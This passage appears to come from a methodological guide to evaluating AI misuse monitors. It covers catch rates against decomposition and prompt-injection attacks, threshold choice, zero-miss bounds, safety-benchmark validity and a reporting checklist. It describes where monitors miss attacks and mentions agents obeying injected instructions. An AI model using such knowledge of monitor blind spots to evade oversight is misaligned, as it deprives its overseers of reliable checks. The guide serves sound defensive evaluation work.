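Pramod and colleagues resampled their transcripts 2,000 times, using the same draws for every monitor. On decomposition attacks, their monitor that reads only the current message had no threshold within the 10% budget in 12% of the repetitions. They counted the monitor as catching nothing in those repetitions, so the interval for its catch rate extends down to zero. They drew transcripts individually, although the harder versions of the attacks share their tasks with the originals. Keeping each pair together would probably have widened the intervals.

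The usual margins of error don't account for mistakes by the grader. If a language model decides whether harm occurred, its verdicts depend on which model it is and how the prompt is worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variation, so the true margins of error were about two to three times as wide. Adding cases narrows the interval but doesn't correct the grader. Testers can grade the cases with several models and prompts, and check a sample by hand.

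The right interval also depends on the claim. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A clearly missed fewer of these 500 attacks than B, but operators will face other attacks, so they need the wider interval that comes from resampling scenarios.

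### What zero misses prove

A mechanism that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If it catches all of n independent attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, by the same formula that gave the number of benign cases needed for a review budget.

| Independent attacks | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
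| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If an operator faces ten harmful tasks a day, a 3% miss rate would let through about 110 a year, and a 0.1% miss rate would let through about four. A developer who has tested 100 attacks can't tell the two rates apart. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 attacks with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

These figures also assume that the cases are independent. If all 3,000 attacks are variations of 25 scenarios, the testers can safely draw conclusions only about scenarios, and up to 11% of similar scenarios could contain an attack that gets through. The testers also can't estimate the correlation within scenarios, because there are no misses to calculate it from.

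A perfect score is weak evidence in a comparison as well. If A misses none of 100 attacks and B misses three, the p-value is 0.25. When all the disagreements favour the same mechanism, at least six are needed for a p-value below 0.05.

The same bound applies to false positives. When Pramod and colleagues ran two of their monitors on Claude Haiku 4.5, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of benign transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none. But the test had only about 130 benign transcripts, so the actual false-positive rate at 10 could be as high as 2.3%.

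### Thresholds chosen on the test data

If testers try every threshold on the test set and report the best result, they give each mechanism an advantage it won't have in use. The size of the advantage differs between mechanisms, so it can change their ranking.

Pramod and colleagues measured this in their misuse-monitoring benchmark. Their main results for timely flags (first flags in the harm window) use the threshold that worked best on the test data. As a check, they set the threshold on a separate tenth of the benign transcripts, so that about 10% of those transcripts scored above it, and repeated this for 500 random splits of the data. On decomposition attacks, the share of timely flags fell by 0.12 on average. The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4.

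| Monitor | Timely flags, best threshold on test data | Timely flags, threshold from separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out suspicious quotations | 49.5% | 35.9% |
| Reads everything, rates the current action | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Reads only the current message | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Reads everything, rates the content | 16.6% | 3.5% |

The monitor that reads only the current message moved from third place to second. The action monitor had beaten it on every measure for both kinds of attack, but its lead on this measure depended on choosing the threshold using the test answers.

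Detection hardly changed, and on prompt injections the share of timely flags fell by less than 0.01. Pramod and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the rule for choosing thresholds rather than to overfitting. A stricter threshold can improve timing by suppressing early flags, so the best threshold for timing is often stricter than the budget requires. The thresholds from separate data were chosen using only benign transcripts, which contain no information about timing. An operator with labelled attacks from another source could use them to choose a threshold for timing, which might recover part of the loss.

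Setting thresholds on separate data can make a comparison unreliable if there are too few cases. In one split of the data, the researchers set thresholds on 58 benign transcripts, aiming to flag 10% of benign cases. With the model Qwen3.6, the quotation monitor then flagged only 1.3% of the benign test transcripts and caught 54% of decomposition attacks, while the monitor that reads only the current message flagged 9.7% and caught 81%. With the best threshold on the test data, the quotation monitor had caught more attacks, 86% to 81%. Testers should therefore use many more benign cases, or average over many splits as the researchers did.

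### Safety scores and general capability

When two oversight mechanisms run on different models, even a statistically sound difference between them may come from the models. The models' published safety scores may not be a sound way to correct for this. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a validity audit of safety benchmarks that examines whether their scores are interchangeable and how closely they follow general ability.

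They ran up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge, in which a model labels 571 stored records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe
- InjecAgent, which tests whether a model acting as an agent obeys injected instructions, in 300 cases
- AgentHarm, which measures how much of 44 harmful tasks an agent completes
- AgentDojo, which also tests injections, but which they ran on only five models.

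They measured general ability with 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

Only R-Judge tests the work that a monitor does. Whether its scores followed general ability depended on the measure:

| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA-Diamond |
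|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of safe records labelled correctly | 0.16 | 0.07 |

More capable models were better at recognising unsafe behaviour, but not clearly better at avoiding false alarms. Flagging everything again scored well on F1, the benchmark's official measure. A program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe to some extent.

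The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but labelled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records correctly. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model may score well because it is incompetent. On InjecAgent, 184 of this model's 300 outputs were invalid. It resisted 32% of attacks if we exclude the invalid outputs, 12% if we count them as successful attacks and 74% if we count them as safe.

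The researchers nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The question in the title has no single answer. After adjusting for general ability, the researchers found no clear link between the safety scores and success on ordinary customer-service tasks, but they could reliably have detected only correlations above about 0.62. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. The 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers, which they did because models from one company tend to resemble each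 other. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is weak evidence about safety in general. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

A model's score as an agent is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a monitor. Testers still need to run each mechanism on the same models. Suppose Mechanism A misses 10% of attacks on Model X, and Mechanism B misses 20% on Model Y. The testers then swap the models, and A misses 22% on Y while B misses 9% on X. B is slightly better on both models, so A's original lead came from Model X. Adjusting the scores for each model's general ability, as measured by MMLU, would be less reliable than swapping the models, because Wang and colleagues found that models with similar general ability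 can differ widely in safety.

Five models are too few to show that one design is better in general. If design A beats design B on all five, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, even if each result is based on thousands of cases.

### What to report

NAAIMES, a network of ten governments and government bodies that includes the US, the UK and the EU, published *Best Practice* in 2026. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, grade all outputs by the same criteria, and record what they changed during tuning, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance covers automated tests of models' capabilities but not tests of safeguards, so a comparison of oversight mechanisms has to add details such as the threat model and the attackers' effort.

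Raw scores are especially useful because readers can use them to check everything else. Pramod and colleagues stored every score for every message, so anyone with the files can apply a different threshold or metric without rerunning a model. If the cases have to stay private, testers can publish the scores with an anonymous number for each case and scenario.

The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for the comparison of A and B.

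| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The decision that depends on the result | Which monitor should we install for email agents? |
| Threat model | Who causes harm, what they control and know, how often they may try, what counts as harm and the deadline for stopping it | An outsider hides instructions in an email and has one attempt. The monitor must flag the case before data leaves the company. |
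| Cases | Sources, dates, labelling method, and numbers of cases and scenarios | 500 attacks from 25 scenarios, written in September 2026, and 3,000 real benign sessions from October |
| Attackers' effort | Time, money, queries and information for each mechanism | 40 hours on each monitor, with its full instructions |
| Conditions | Models, records available, cost, tuning and who ran the test | Both monitors on the same two models, with 20 rounds of tuning each |
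| Thresholds | The data used to set them, and the intended and actual false-positive rates | Set on 1,000 other benign sessions for a rate of 1%; actual rates 0.9% and 1.1% |
| Results by attack family | Cases, misses and shared misses | Data theft: A missed 4 of 100 and B missed 15, including 3 of the same attacks |
| Intervals | The interval for the difference, what the testers resampled and how many comparisons they made | B missed 3 points more (−2 to 8), resampling scenarios; one comparison |
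| Raw scores | Every score with its label, family and scenario, and the treatment of invalid outputs | Scores for all 3,500 cases; six unreadable answers counted as "not flagged" |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who could change or block publication, and who has a stake in a mechanism | A's developer paid for the test but could not change the report |
| Unsupported claims | Conclusions that readers might draw but the test can't justify | The test doesn't show that A is better than B on new scenarios, or how either handles an agent that misbehaves on its own. |
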